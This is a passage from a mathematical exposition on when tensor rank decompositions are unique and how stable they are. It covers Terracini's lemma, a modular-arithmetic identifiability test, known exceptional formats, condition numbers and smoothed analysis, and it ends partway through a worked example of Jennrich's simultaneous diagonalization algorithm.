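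The secant variety has dimension at most r(3n − 2). If its dimension is smaller than both this number and n³, the format is defective at rank r. Yang (2013) explains in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* that a defective format gives infinitely many decompositions. If the dimension equals r(3n − 2), almost every tensor in the secant variety has only finitely many.

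In 1911, Alessandro Terracini found how to compute this dimension. If we change the vectors of one term by small amounts da, db and dc, the term changes, to first order, by

da ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ db ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ dc.

All changes of this form make up the tangent space at the term, which has dimension 3n − 2. When we change all r terms at once, their changes add up, so the tangent space of the secant variety at the sum of r general terms is the span of the tangent spaces at those terms. This is Terracini's lemma. For n = 10 and r = 35, we can write vectors that span these tangent spaces as the columns of a 1000 × 980 matrix. If the matrix has rank 980, the format is not defective at rank 35.

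### Why finitely many decompositions need not mean one

A dimension count rules out continuous families of decompositions but not a separate second decomposition. Similarly, the function x² has a nonzero derivative at x = 2, so no other number close to 2 has the same square, but the derivative at 2 can't be used to detect the other solution of x² = 4, which is −2.

Generic identifiability fails for 4 × 4 × 4 tensors of rank 6, even though finding a decomposition means solving 64 equations in only 60 unknowns. Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that almost every such tensor has exactly two decompositions. The 4 × 4 × 4 format matters in phylogenetics, where each index can stand for one of the four nucleotides of DNA.

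Terracini's lemma can also rule out a second decomposition. Suppose that a general tensor T is the sum of x₁, …, x_r and also the sum of y₁, …, y_r, where all the terms have rank one. Let H be the tangent space to the secant variety at T. By the lemma, H is the span of the tangent spaces at the x's, and it also contains those at the y's. So if the x's are, up to scaling, the only rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces lie in H, there is no second decomposition.

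Chiantini and Ottaviani call a format tangentially weakly defective at rank r if H contains the tangent space at a further rank-one tensor. An older notion, weak defectivity, replaces H with a general hyperplane that contains H. Such a hyperplane can contain tangent spaces that H does not, so a test for weak defectivity fails more often. For 2 × 3 matrices, for example, the tangent space at one rank-one matrix contains no other tangent space, but a general hyperplane through it contains the tangent spaces at a line of rank-one matrices.

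Even tangential weak defectivity does not always rule out uniqueness. In *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014) found a class of formats in which H contains extra tangent spaces at the highest subgeneric rank but the decomposition is still unique. The smallest of these formats is 8 × 3 × 3 × 2.

### A computer test with random terms

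Finding every rank-one tensor whose tangent space lies in H would require solving a large system of polynomial equations. Chiantini and colleagues avoid this by proving that if generic uniqueness fails in a nondefective format, these rank-one tensors include a curve through each of x₁, …, x_r. They then need only check whether x₁ is isolated among these tensors, which they can do with linear algebra.

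The curve comes from gradually changing the weights of the terms in a second decomposition, into the y's. H depends on the y's but not on their weights, so it stays fixed while the tensor moves. The original decomposition must move along with the tensor. Since the tensor leaves the span of the x's, at least one x must trace out a curve, and the tangent space at that x stays in H as it moves. The x's are general and interchangeable, so there is such a curve through each of them.

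For n = 10 and r = 35, the test has these steps:

1. Choose 35 rank-one terms at random, using integers modulo 127.
2. Build the 1000 × 980 matrix whose columns span their tangent spaces.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to find the linear equations that define H. There should be 1000 − 980 = 20 of them. If there are more, the format may be defective, and the test stops without a conclusion.
4. Substitute a general rank-one tensor a ⊗ b ⊗ c into each equation. This gives 20 polynomials in the entries of a, b and c, and the tangent space at a ⊗ b ⊗ c lies in H exactly when all their first derivatives vanish.
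5. Compute the second derivatives of the 20 polynomials at x₁. Apart from rescaling, a rank-one tensor can move in 27 directions, so this gives 20 matrices of size 27 × 27. Place them side by side and compute the rank. If it is 27, the tangent space leaves H whichever way x₁ moves, so x₁ is isolated and almost every sum of 35 terms has a unique decomposition.

For 4 × 4 × 4 tensors of rank 6, step 5 gives four 9 × 9 matrices. Their combined rank is at most 8 because x₁ can always move along a curve.

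A smaller case can be done by hand. Take 3 × 3 × 3 tensors and the three terms e_i ⊗ e_i ⊗ e_i, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the standard basis vectors. The tangent space at the first term consists of the tensors that are zero wherever fewer than two indices equal 1. H therefore consists of the tensors that are zero at the six positions with three different indices. For the tangent space at a ⊗ b ⊗ c to lie in H, b(j)c(k) must be zero whenever j ≠ k, and the same must hold for the other two pairs of vectors. If b(1) is nonzero, then c is a multiple of e₁, and so are a and b. Only the three original terms pass, so almost every sum of three terms in this format has a unique decomposition. (Kruskal's theorem gives the same result.)

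### Why one success is enough

The ranks in steps 3 and 5 are as large as possible when certain determinants are nonzero. Up to common factors, these determinants are polynomials in the entries of the chosen vectors. One successful run proves that none of them is the zero polynomial, so the test would succeed for almost every choice of terms.

Working modulo 127 avoids rounding errors without weakening the proof, because an integer that is nonzero modulo 127 is nonzero. A failed run proves nothing, because the cause may be an unlucky choice of terms or a determinant divisible by 127. For some n × n × 2 formats, Chiantini and colleagues had to switch to the larger prime 8,191.

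A successful run does not show that the tensor in that run has a unique decomposition. Terracini's lemma concerns general sums, and a particular tensor may be a singular point of the secant variety, where the argument with a single tangent space fails. To certify a particular tensor, one must first show that it is not a singular point. Chiantini and colleagues did so for a 5 × 5 × 5 tensor of rank 7, one more than the highest rank Kruskal's theorem covers in that format. *On the strong base locus of a projective variety* (2026) gives a related criterion with the same difficulty. Its other conditions are easy to check for tensors, but the singular points of secant varieties are not known in general.

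### Formats where uniqueness fails

If uniqueness holds generically at some rank, it also holds at all lower ranks, so proving it at a format's highest subgeneric rank proves it for every subgeneric rank. Chiantini and colleagues tested 75,993 formats this way, and all of them passed. The test covered every format with at most 15,000 entries, apart from the known exceptions, whereas the previous limit was 100 entries. For n × n × n tensors, the new limit includes every n up to 24.

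The known exceptions with a fixed shape are few:

| Format | Rank | Decompositions of almost every such tensor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 3 | 5 | Infinitely many |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | Exactly two |
| 6 × 6 × 3 | 8 | More than one, but finitely many |
| n × n × 2 × 2 | 2n − 1 | Infinitely many |
| 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 5 | More than one, but finitely many |

Uniqueness can also fail when one dimension is much larger than the others. For third-order tensors, this can happen when n₁ > (n₂ − 1)(n₃ − 1) + 1 and the rank is at least (n₂ − 1)(n₃ − 1) + 1. For example, the six 3 × 3 slices of a general 6 × 3 × 3 tensor of rank 5 span a five-dimensional space of matrices that contains six rank-one matrices up to scaling. Any five of these can serve as the terms, so the tensor has six decompositions.

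### Theorems for tensors of every size

No finite list of computations covers all n, but Strassen proved in 1983 that uniqueness holds generically for n × n × n tensors up to rank ⌊n³/(3n − 2)⌋ − n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. His theorem required a parity condition that later work removed. Chiantini and Ottaviani's theorem also covers tensors with unequal dimensions, but it is weaker for n × n × n tensors, guaranteeing generic uniqueness up to rank n²/16, or n²/4 when n is a power of 2. They split the range of one index into two parts and place some of the terms entirely in each part, which reduces a large format to smaller ones.

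A more recent approach derives uniqueness from dimension counts alone. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, established the connection, and Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, sharpened it. For n × n × n tensors, their theorem requires that r + 1 be at most the critical rank and that the format not be defective at rank r + 1. Almost every sum of r terms then has a unique decomposition. (The theorem also has a condition on how tangent spaces vary, but every smooth variety satisfies it, including the Segre variety.)

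If uniqueness fails at rank r, the tangent spaces at a whole family of rank-one tensors lie in H. Massarenti and Mella use this family to show that the tangent space at an additional general term overlaps with H. Adding that term therefore increases the dimension by less than 3n − 2, so the format is defective at rank r + 1.

Lickteig showed in 1985 that n × n × n tensors are defective only for n = 3. Combining his theorem with Massarenti and Mella's gives generic uniqueness at every rank up to ⌊n³/(3n − 2)⌋ − 1, which is one less than the best possible value. The table compares the largest rank each result covers.

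| n | Kruskal | Splitting an index | Strassen | Nondefectivity | Critical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 25 | 34 | 35.7 |
| 24 | 35 | 64 | 173 | 196 | 197.5 |
| 100 | 149 | 1,024 | 3,255 | 3,354 | 3,355.7 |

The computer test covers the last rank, which the general theorem omits, for n up to 24, except at n = 4, where identifiability is known to fail. The theorem can't include the last rank because identifiability fails there for 4 × 4 × 4 tensors, at rank 6. It also fails at the last rank for 6 × 6 × 3 and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 tensors.

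In other formats, one must first prove that the secant varieties have the expected dimension. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, do this using symmetry. They prove that a variety of dimension N in a space of dimension D is not defective at any rank up to D/N − N if a group of linear maps preserves the variety but no subspace other than zero and the whole space. Rank-one tensors satisfy this condition, with the group given by invertible matrices acting on each index.

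Their proof adds general terms one at a time and tracks how much the next tangent space overlaps with the span of the earlier ones. Suppose the overlap is nonzero and stays the same size after one more term. Then we can swap the terms for other general terms without changing the overlap, so its vectors lie in the span for every general choice of terms. The vectors with this property form a nonzero subspace that the group preserves, so it must be the whole space, and the span was already full. So once an overlap appears, it grows at every step until the span is full, which takes at most N steps. The span cannot be full before D/N terms, so there is no overlap up to D/N − N terms.

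For n = 100, this gives nondefectivity up to rank 3,057, which is weaker than Lickteig's theorem. But the same argument covers many other kinds of decomposition, including some that arise from mixtures of Gaussians. *On defectivity of joins, reducible secants and Fröberg's conjecture* (2025) extends the argument to varieties with several components. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (2026) applies it to mixtures of models in which each observation is a linear combination of independent signals. The paper proves nondefectivity for moments of order d ≥ 5 in more than d dimensions, up to an explicit number of mixture components.

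### Symmetric tensors

Many tensors in statistics are symmetric, meaning that reordering the indices does not change an entry. The topic-model tensor Σ w_r μ_r ⊗ μ_r ⊗ μ_r is an example. Each term repeats one vector, so it has only n unknowns, and the tensor has fewer distinct entries to match. For order 3, the critical rank becomes (n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which is 22 for n = 10 and 1,717 for n = 100.

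Here the answer is complete. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, finished the proof that almost every symmetric tensor of order at least 3 has a unique symmetric decomposition at every rank below the critical one, with three exceptions:

- order 6 in three dimensions, at rank 9
- order 4 in four dimensions, at rank 8
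- order 3 in six dimensions, at rank 9

In each exception, a generic tensor has exactly two decompositions. For the order-3 exception, Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness up to rank 8, but uniqueness fails at rank 9.

Elliptic curves cause all three failures. In the order-6 case, each term corresponds to a point in the plane, and the equations defining H correspond to degree-6 curves that are singular at the nine given points. Exactly one cubic curve passes through nine general points. The square of its equation defines the only degree-6 curve singular at all nine, and that curve is singular along the entire cubic. Every point of the cubic therefore gives a term whose tangent space lies in H. The cubic is an elliptic curve, and the geometry of such curves leads to exactly two decompositions.

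The other two exceptions arise the same way in projective spaces of dimension 3 and 5. In dimension m, elliptic curves of the relevant kind depend on (m + 1)² parameters, and requiring a curve to pass through a given point imposes m − 1 conditions. The number of conditions can equal the number of parameters only if m − 1 divides (m + 1)², which happens only for m = 2, 3 and 5.

Chiantini and colleagues found the order-3 exception when they ran their computer test on symmetric tensors. Published lists had left it out because Ottaviani had overlooked an assumption when summarizing earlier theorems. They learned only while finishing the paper that Kristian Ranestad and Claire Voisin had already proved that this case is an exception.

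### Real factors

These theorems concern complex factors, while the factors in most applications are real. Generic uniqueness carries over to real factors because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a set of real points with positive measure. If a sum of real terms has no other complex decomposition, it has no other real one.

Failures of identifiability do not carry over so simply from the complex to the real numbers. The complex conjugate of any decomposition of a real tensor is also a decomposition of that tensor. If a general 4 × 4 × 4 tensor is a sum of six real terms, its only other complex decomposition must therefore be its own conjugate, so its terms are real or come in conjugate pairs. If any are paired, the original decomposition is the only real one.

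Almost all complex tensors of a given format have the same rank, called the generic rank, but real tensors may not. For example, a random real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has rank 2 or rank 3, each with positive probability.

### Distance from the exceptional set

None of these proofs bounds how close a typical tensor lies to one with several decompositions. They show that some determinant is not identically zero, but not how large it usually is. The computer test cannot show this either, because it works modulo 127, where a number can be zero or nonzero but not small.

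Even a lower bound on the determinant would not be enough, because some tensors with several decompositions may be singular points of the secant variety where the determinant is nonzero. Nobody has equations for those points in general.

For n = 10 and r = 35, the secant variety has dimension 980 in a space of dimension 1,000, so almost any noise in the entries moves the tensor off it. The measured tensor then typically has rank 36 and infinitely many exact decompositions. A user must therefore look for 35 terms that fit approximately, which the theorems on generic uniqueness do not cover.

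The theorems do not rule out that every tensor with only one decomposition is very close to the exceptional set of tensors with several. For example, parallel lines in the plane spaced a millionth of a unit apart cover no area, yet every point of the plane is within half a millionth of a unit of one of them.

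## Why unique factors can still be impossible to estimate

Two tensors can be almost equal, each with only one decomposition, and still have very different terms. Take two vectors a and b of length one at right angles, write v^⊗3 for v ⊗ v ⊗ v, and let

T_n = n(a + b/n)^⊗3 − n a^⊗3.

Here n is any positive integer, not the dimension. The vectors a and a + b/n are not parallel, so each factor matrix has Kruskal rank 2. The three Kruskal ranks sum to 6 = 2·2 + 2, so T_n has rank 2 and a unique decomposition for every n.

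When we multiply out the powers, the large multiples of a^⊗3 cancel:

T_n = W + (1/n)(a ⊗ b ⊗ b + b ⊗ a ⊗ b + b ⊗ b ⊗ a) + (1/n²) b^⊗3,

where W = a ⊗ a ⊗ b + a ⊗ b ⊗ a + b ⊗ a ⊗ a. So T_100 and T_200 both have size about 1.7, and the distance between them is only about 0.009. But the terms of T_100 have size 100, while those of T_200 have size 200. Someone who knows the tensor to within one percent cannot tell whether its terms have size 100, 200 or 10,000.

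This is consistent with the robust version of Kruskal's theorem, because the tolerance it guarantees shrinks quickly as τ and the factor lengths grow, and τ is about 1.4n for these factors.

### Border rank and missing best approximations

W has rank three, but T_n, a sum of two terms, approaches it as n grows, so W has border rank two. No sum of two terms is a best fit to W, because every such sum leaves some error and T_n leaves a smaller one if n is large enough. A program that keeps improving its two-term fit to W will produce ever larger terms of opposite sign.

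Matrices of rank at most r cannot converge to a matrix of higher rank. The singular value decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of orthogonal terms, none larger than the matrix itself, so the terms stay bounded and the limit is still a sum of at most r terms. De Silva and Lim's *Tensor Rank and the Ill-Posedness of the Best Low-Rank Approximation Problem* shows that, for each r from 2 up to the smallest dimension, some tensors of order three or more have no best approximation of rank r. Whenever tensors of rank at most r converge to a tensor of higher rank, at least two of their terms must grow without bound. Researchers in chemistry and psychology had already seen such growing terms when fitting data, and called them degeneracies.

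Cancellation requires terms of opposite sign. If all factors must be nonnegative, as spectra and concentrations are, no term can be larger than the sum, and a best approximation always exists.

Tensors without a best approximation are more common than the exceptions to generic uniqueness, as the 2 × 2 × 2 format shows most clearly. Such a tensor consists of two 2 × 2 slices A₁ and A₂, and the determinant of sA₁ + tA₂ is a quadratic polynomial in s and t. If its discriminant Δ is positive, two different combinations of the slices are singular, and the tensor decomposes into two terms. If Δ is negative, no real combination is singular, and the tensor has rank three.

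De Silva and Lim prove that no 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three has a best rank-two approximation. Suppose that Δ < 0 for a rank-three tensor A, and that B is its best rank-two approximation. B must lie on the boundary Δ = 0, because from any point with Δ > 0 we could move a little closer to A while keeping Δ positive. The two terms of a rank-two tensor on this boundary have parallel vectors in at least one index. Because A has rank three, we can move from such a B along the boundary to a point closer to A. The new point may have rank three, but rank-two tensors come arbitrarily close to it, so some of them are closer to A than B is.

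These failures are common. If the eight entries are independent standard normal numbers, Δ is negative with probability 1 − π/4, so about 21 percent of such tensors have no best rank-two approximation. For larger third-order tensors, de Silva and Lim show that the set of tensors without a best rank-two approximation contains an open set, so such tensors have positive probability under any density that is positive everywhere.

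Many of these tensors are far from any rank-two tensor, and nobody would fit two terms to them. For estimation, the danger is that noise may carry a rank-two tensor across the boundary. In the 2 × 2 × 2 format, small errors cannot do this when Δ is well above zero. T_n, however, is very close to the boundary. With a′ = a + b/(2n), and W′ built from a′ and b in the same way as W from a and b,

T_n = W′ + b^⊗3/(4n²).

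T_100 lies only 0.000025 away from W′, a tensor of rank three, so an error of that size can turn a tensor with a unique decomposition into one with no best two-term fit.

### The condition number

The condition number κ measures how sensitive a decomposition is to error. Suppose T has a unique decomposition into r terms. If T changes slightly to another tensor of rank r, the terms change too. The condition number is the largest possible ratio of the change in the terms to the change in T, in the limit of very small changes. Each change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the entries. If κ is 1,000, an error of 0.0001 in T can shift the terms by about 0.1.

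Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The Average Condition Number of Most Tensor Rank Decomposition Problems Is Infinite*, use a formula for κ that involves the tangent spaces from Terracini's lemma. Choose an orthonormal basis for the tangent space at each rank-one term, and place these bases side by side as the columns of one matrix U. Then

κ = 1/σ_min(U),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. To see why, let x hold the coordinates of a small change in all the terms. The terms then change by |x| in total, and the tensor changes by Ux. The ratio |x|/|Ux| is largest when x points in the direction that U shrinks the most.

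The condition number is computed from nearly the same matrix as the computer test for generic identifiability. The test only checks that the matrix's columns are independent, whereas the condition number measures how close they are to being dependent for the given factors.

For T_n, the formula gives a κ of about 2.8n³, which is 2.8 million for n = 100. The step from T_100 to T_200 magnifies the change by a factor of only about 16,000, because it isn't the worst possible change. A worse one keeps a′ fixed. For every m,

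W′ + b^⊗3/(4m²) = m(a′ + b/(2m))^⊗3 − m(a′ − b/(2m))^⊗3.

At m = 100 this is T_100. Raising m to 200 again doubles the size of the terms but changes the tensor by only about 0.00002.

Noise usually changes a tensor's rank, so a measured tensor seldom has rank r even when the true tensor does. If the measured tensor has a nearest tensor of rank r, that tensor is at most twice as far from the true one as the measured tensor is. The condition number applies to the error in this nearest tensor, provided that error is small.

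A moderate κ is still weaker than robust identifiability, because κ only describes decompositions close to the given one. Almost every 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 6 has two separate decompositions, and each can have a moderate κ. T_n, by contrast, has only one decomposition but an enormous κ, so neither uniqueness nor stability implies the other.

### Distance from ill-posed decompositions

When the tangent spaces at the terms overlap, the columns of U are dependent, κ is infinite, and the decomposition is ill-posed. One example is a ⊗ a ⊗ c + b ⊗ b ⊗ c, which belongs to a continuous family of decompositions of the same tensor.

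For many problems in numerical analysis, the condition number is the reciprocal of the distance to the nearest ill-posed input. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) describe two such relations for tensors in *On the Average Condition Number of Tensor Rank Decompositions*. In the exact one, the condition number κ is the reciprocal of the distance from the r tangent spaces to the nearest r subspaces of the same dimension that overlap. Those subspaces need not be tangent spaces of any rank-one tensors, so this distance is hard to interpret in terms of factors.

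The other relation uses the factors themselves. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven measure the angles through which the vectors must turn to reach an ill-posed decomposition, with weights that depend on the dimensions, and prove that

κ ≥ 1/distance.

Factors close to an ill-posed decomposition are therefore always sensitive to noise. The inequality does not show that factors far from every ill-posed decomposition are robust to noise, and its bound can be loose, as it is for T_n. T_n becomes ill-posed if the two vectors are made parallel in a single index, which takes a turn of about 1/n. The inequality then gives a lower bound for κ of order n. The true value is of order n³ because the vectors are nearly parallel in all three indices and the effects compound.

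### The average over random tensors

To study κ beyond single extreme examples, Beltrán and colleagues (2019) average it over random tensors of rank at most r, with a density proportional to exp(−|T|²/2). They prove that for rank two the average is infinite in every format of order three or more. It is also infinite for most higher ranks, under mild conditions on the dimensions and on generic identifiability. As all dimensions grow, these conditions cover every rank from two up to a fraction of the critical rank, and that fraction approaches one.

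The proof for rank two shows that tensors much like T_n make the average infinite. A rank-two tensor can be written as λX + μY, where X and Y are rank-one tensors of length one and λ and μ are positive weights. If Y is within a small distance θ of −X, both weights can be as large as about 1/θ while the sum remains moderate. A density on tensors depends only on the size of the sum, so it includes all these pairs of huge, nearly cancelling terms. Pairs with small θ are rare, but the range of possible weights outweighs their rarity. The average is at least a constant times the integral of 1/θ² near θ = 0, which diverges.

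The argument extends to higher ranks because adding a term to a decomposition adds columns to U, which cannot increase its smallest singular value. A decomposition that contains a badly conditioned pair of terms is therefore at least as badly conditioned as the pair.

Much of this sensitivity is in the sizes of the terms. The sizes double from T_100 to T_200, but the terms scaled to length one change by only about 0.009, no more than the tensor changes. Beltrán and colleagues define an angular condition number that measures only the change in the scaled terms. For T_100 it is about 245, compared with 2.8 million for κ. They prove that the average angular condition number over random rank-two tensors is finite, and conjecture the same for all ranks.

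They recommend that algorithms find the directions first and then solve for the sizes, which is a linear least-squares problem. The sizes remain sensitive, but this confines the sensitivity to a step that standard linear algebra can carry out with a fixed amount of computation. A chemist might therefore be able to trust the shapes of the spectra but not the amounts. The angular condition number is more relevant to claims about which directions a data set contains.

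### Drawing the tensor or drawing the factors

There are two natural ways to choose a random tensor of rank r. The first is to draw the tensor itself from a density on the rank-r tensors, as Beltrán and colleagues do. The second is to draw the factors, for instance with independent Gaussian entries, and sum the resulting terms. The second is much easier to program, and researchers commonly use it to test algorithms.

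Drawing the tensor at random and drawing its factors at random give different distributions of κ. In many problems, drawing the input at random produces easier instances than drawing the answer. Beltrán and colleagues give the example of finding the vector that a matrix with one more column than rows sends to zero. The average condition number is finite if we draw the matrix at random, but infinite if we draw the vector first and then a random matrix that sends it to zero. For tensor decomposition, they find that drawing the answer produces the easier instances. Drawing the tensor gives a lot of weight to huge terms that nearly cancel, and such terms have nearly the same direction. Independent Gaussian factors seldom have nearly the same direction in every index, so Beltrán and colleagues warn that tests on random factors are strongly biased towards easy instances.

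Even when the factors are random, the average condition number κ depends on the tensor's dimensions. In a p × q × 2 tensor, the third factors lie in a plane, where two random directions are within an angle ε of each other with probability of order ε. When they are that close, κ is at least of order 1/ε, so its average is infinite, as Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove. If the third factors lie in three-dimensional space instead, the probability falls to order ε². The average of κ² is still infinite, but this argument no longer forces the average of κ to be. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven conjecture that the average of κ is finite when all three dimensions are at least 3, for ranks up to some limit that is at least 2.

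In simulations of random 7 × 7 × 2 tensors with seven terms, κ exceeded 10,000 in 10 percent of cases and 400,000 in 1 percent. More terms make a near-coincidence more likely, because r terms form about r²/2 pairs. *Pencil-Based Algorithms for Tensor Rank Decomposition Are Not Stable* (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2018) shows that for a third dimension of 2 and large r, κ exceeds 4r² with probability at least about 5 percent. For a third dimension d, the typical scale of the paper's lower bound on κ is r^(2/(d−1)). With 35 terms, this scale is 1,225 for d = 2 but only about 2.2 for d = 10.

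Smoothed analysis also puts the randomness in the factors, and in high dimensions its noise makes two factors very unlikely to remain nearly parallel. So a guarantee in the smoothed model can hold with high probability even where the average over random tensors is infinite, because the two results average over different distributions.

Which draw is more realistic depends on where the data come from. Beltrán and colleagues argue that practical problems tend to resemble random inputs rather than random answers. That is reasonable when someone fits r terms to summarize a tensor with no known cause. But in a mixture of fluorescent compounds, the spectra and concentrations produce the tensor, so a distribution over factors seems the better model.

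### An infinite average with moderate typical values

Rare, enormous values of κ can make its average infinite even if nearly all its values are small.

In the 2019 paper, Beltrán and colleagues measured how often κ is large in five small formats whose critical rank is a whole number. They filled tensors with independent Gaussian entries, decomposed each at the critical rank, and kept those with a real decomposition until they had 100,000 per format. In every format, the share of tensors with κ above x was close to a·x^(−c) for large x, with c between 0.64 and 0.69. The angular condition number followed the same kind of curve, with c between 1.63 and 1.89. The average is infinite when c is at most 1 and finite otherwise, so these results agree with the theorem and with the conjecture about directions.

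The table gives the condition numbers implied by the fitted curves. Depending on the column, 10 percent or 1 percent of tensors have a larger condition number than the one shown.

| Format and rank | κ, top 10% | κ, top 1% | Angular, top 10% | Angular, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 2, rank 2 | 16 | 430 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 3 × 3 × 2, rank 3 | 110 | 3,500 | 8.4 | 29 |
| 4 × 4 × 2, rank 4 | 420 | 15,000 | 13 | 45 |
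| 5 × 5 × 2, rank 5 | 1,300 | 45,000 | 19 | 64 |
| 5 × 4 × 3, rank 6 | 4,300 | 150,000 | 70 | 290 |

Nine out of ten random 2 × 2 × 2 tensors of rank two therefore have a κ below about 16, which is harmless for most purposes. The average κ is infinite because tensors with κ above a given threshold become only about five times rarer when the threshold rises tenfold, so each further factor of ten adds more to the average than the last. A user who knows the size of the noise learns more from the chance that κ is too large for that noise than from the average. But in these experiments that chance grows quickly with the size of the tensor, and the largest format tested has only 60 entries. The experiments also use the critical rank of each format, above which almost no sum of terms has a unique decomposition, and lower ranks may well be easier.

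### When a thin bad set is harmless

Generic identifiability theorems guarantee that the set of non-identifiable factors has measure zero. With noise, factors close to this set are almost as hard to estimate as factors in it, so the relevant volume is that of the tube of points within some distance ε of the set.

Suppose that the bad set lies in the zero set of a polynomial of degree D in N variables, and that noise of size σ moves the factors from wherever an adversary put them. A theorem of Peter Bürgisser, Felipe Cucker and Martin Lotz bounds the probability of landing in the tube by a constant times

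N · D · ε/σ.

Counting intersections with lines explains this formula. Let the noise be uniform in a ball of radius σ. A typical line meets the zero set in at most D points, because a polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D roots. The same line meets the sphere around the ball in two points. By a classical formula of Crofton, the area of a surface is proportional to the average number of times that lines cross it, so the part of the bad set inside the ball has at most D/2 times the area of the sphere. For small ε, the tube's volume is about 2ε times that area. The ball's volume is σ/N times the area of the sphere, and dividing the two volumes gives N·D·ε/σ. (The full theorem also handles the curvature of the bad set, which this argument ignores.)

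The bound does not depend on the adversary's choice or the shape of the bad set. If N and D are polynomial in the problem size, then with high probability noise keeps the factors at least an inverse-polynomial distance from the bad set. A measure-zero set of this kind is therefore harmless for smoothed analysis.

If D is exponential, the bound is uninformative at any distance that matters in practice. About two million of the parallel lines mentioned earlier, which are a millionth of a unit apart, cross a disc of radius one. Together they have degree two million, so the bound exceeds 1 when ε is half a millionth. At that ε, the tubes around the lines also cover the whole disc.

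Kruskal's condition has the same difficulty at its highest rank. For 100 × 100 × 100 tensors of rank 149, it requires all roughly 10⁴⁰ sets of 100 columns in each factor matrix to be independent. The bad set for one factor matrix is the zero set of the product of the determinants of these column sets, which has degree about 10⁴². With 14,900 entries in the matrix, the bound becomes useful only for ε below about 10⁻⁴⁶σ. Rademacher and Shu's exponentially ill-conditioned column sets show that random factors do come that close to violating Kruskal's condition, so the bound is not simply pessimistic.

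The set of ill-posed decompositions has a much lower degree. For 10 × 10 × 10 tensors of rank 35, the tangent spaces are spanned by the 980 columns of a matrix whose entries are products of two factor entries. Because the format is not defective, at least one 980 × 980 minor of this matrix is not identically zero. This minor has degree 1,960 and vanishes on every ill-posed decomposition. The factors have 1,050 entries, so the bound is about two million times ε/σ, up to the constant. For d × d × d tensors of rank r, the same count gives about 18d²r²ε/σ, which is polynomial at every rank where the format is not defective, including ranks far beyond those that Kruskal's theorem covers.

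This calculation shows that the factors stay away from ill-posed decompositions, but it does not guarantee robust recovery, because the inequality between κ and the distance to those decompositions bounds κ only from below. For T_n, κ grows like the cube of the reciprocal of that distance, and the exponent could be higher with more terms.

The other gap is that a second decomposition may lie far from the first. Finding the factors that have such a second decomposition requires eliminating the second set of factors from a large system of cubic equations. General bounds on the degree of the resulting set are products of the equations' degrees, so they grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. With degree bounds this large, the tube bound gives no useful distance from the set where uniqueness fails, even though that set has measure zero.

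## Smoothed analysis and polynomial-time recovery of tensor factors

Degree bounds are too weak to show that randomly perturbed factors stay away from those with a second decomposition, but a recovery algorithm can provide a more direct proof. If an algorithm provably returns the factors whenever a few matrices built from them are far from singular, then no second decomposition exists under that condition. We then only have to show that random perturbations keep those matrices far from singular. This approach gives noise-tolerant recovery in polynomial time, but for n × n × n tensors it works only up to rank n, whereas generic uniqueness holds up to rank about n²/3.

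### The smoothed guarantee

In the smoothed model, an adversary chooses the factors, and Gaussian noise then shifts each vector by about ρ. The algorithm receives the tensor of the shifted factors plus an error tensor E, which may also be adversarial as long as its entries are small.

Bhaskara and colleagues proved their theorem for tensors of any fixed order ℓ with r terms, where

r ≤ n^⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋ / 2.

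If the entries of E are at most ε(ρ/n)^(3^ℓ), the algorithm recovers every shifted term to within ε. It runs in time n^(C·3^ℓ) and fails with probability at most exp(−C·n^(1/3^ℓ)), for a constant C. At order 5, the theorem covers n²/2 terms, far more than the dimension n of the factors.

These bounds are polynomial for fixed ℓ, but the exponents are very large. For ℓ = 5, n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the tolerated error is 10⁻⁷²⁹ times ε. The bound on the failure probability depends on n^(1/243), which is only about 1.02, so it is nearly worthless at that size. Nima Anari and colleagues later improved both exponents. In the version that Vijayaraghavan presents, the tolerated error is ε/(n/ρ)^O(ℓ), the running time is (n/ρ)^O(ℓ), and the failure probability is exponentially small in n. Here O(ℓ) means at most a constant times ℓ.

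A small failure probability matters for two reasons. First, as Bhaskara and colleagues point out, the random shift happens only once, so someone with an unlucky set of factors cannot draw another. Second, a weak bound on the failure probability may not be enough to bound the average running time. Suppose we could show only that a smallest singular value falls below γ with probability √γ, and that the algorithm takes time 1/γ. The running time could then exceed t with probability up to 1/√t, which is too weak a bound to show that the average is finite.

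One could perturb the entries of the tensor instead of its factors. Vijayaraghavan doubts that this would make the problem easier, because an algorithm for that model would probably also give good approximations for worst-case tensors.

### Simultaneous diagonalization

Richard Harshman published the core of the algorithm in 1970 and credited the idea to Jennrich. It needs only two slices of the tensor, which in the fluorescence example are the readings for two mixtures.

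Suppose two compounds have emission spectra a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), and excitation spectra b₁ = (1, 2) and b₂ = (1, 0). The first mixture contains one unit of each compound. The second contains three units of the first compound and two of the second. The readings are then a matrix M₁ with rows (2, 2) and (1, 0), and a matrix M₂ with rows (5, 6) and (2, 0). The algorithm recovers the compounds from these eight numbers:

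1. Compute M₂M₁⁻¹, which has rows (3, −1) and (0, 2).
2. Find its eigenvectors. They are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 3 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2, and these are the emission spectra.
3. Do the same for the transpose of M₁⁻¹M₂, which has rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 3). Its eigenvectors are (1, 2) with eigenvalue 3 and (1, 0) with eigenvalue 2, and these are the excitation spectra.
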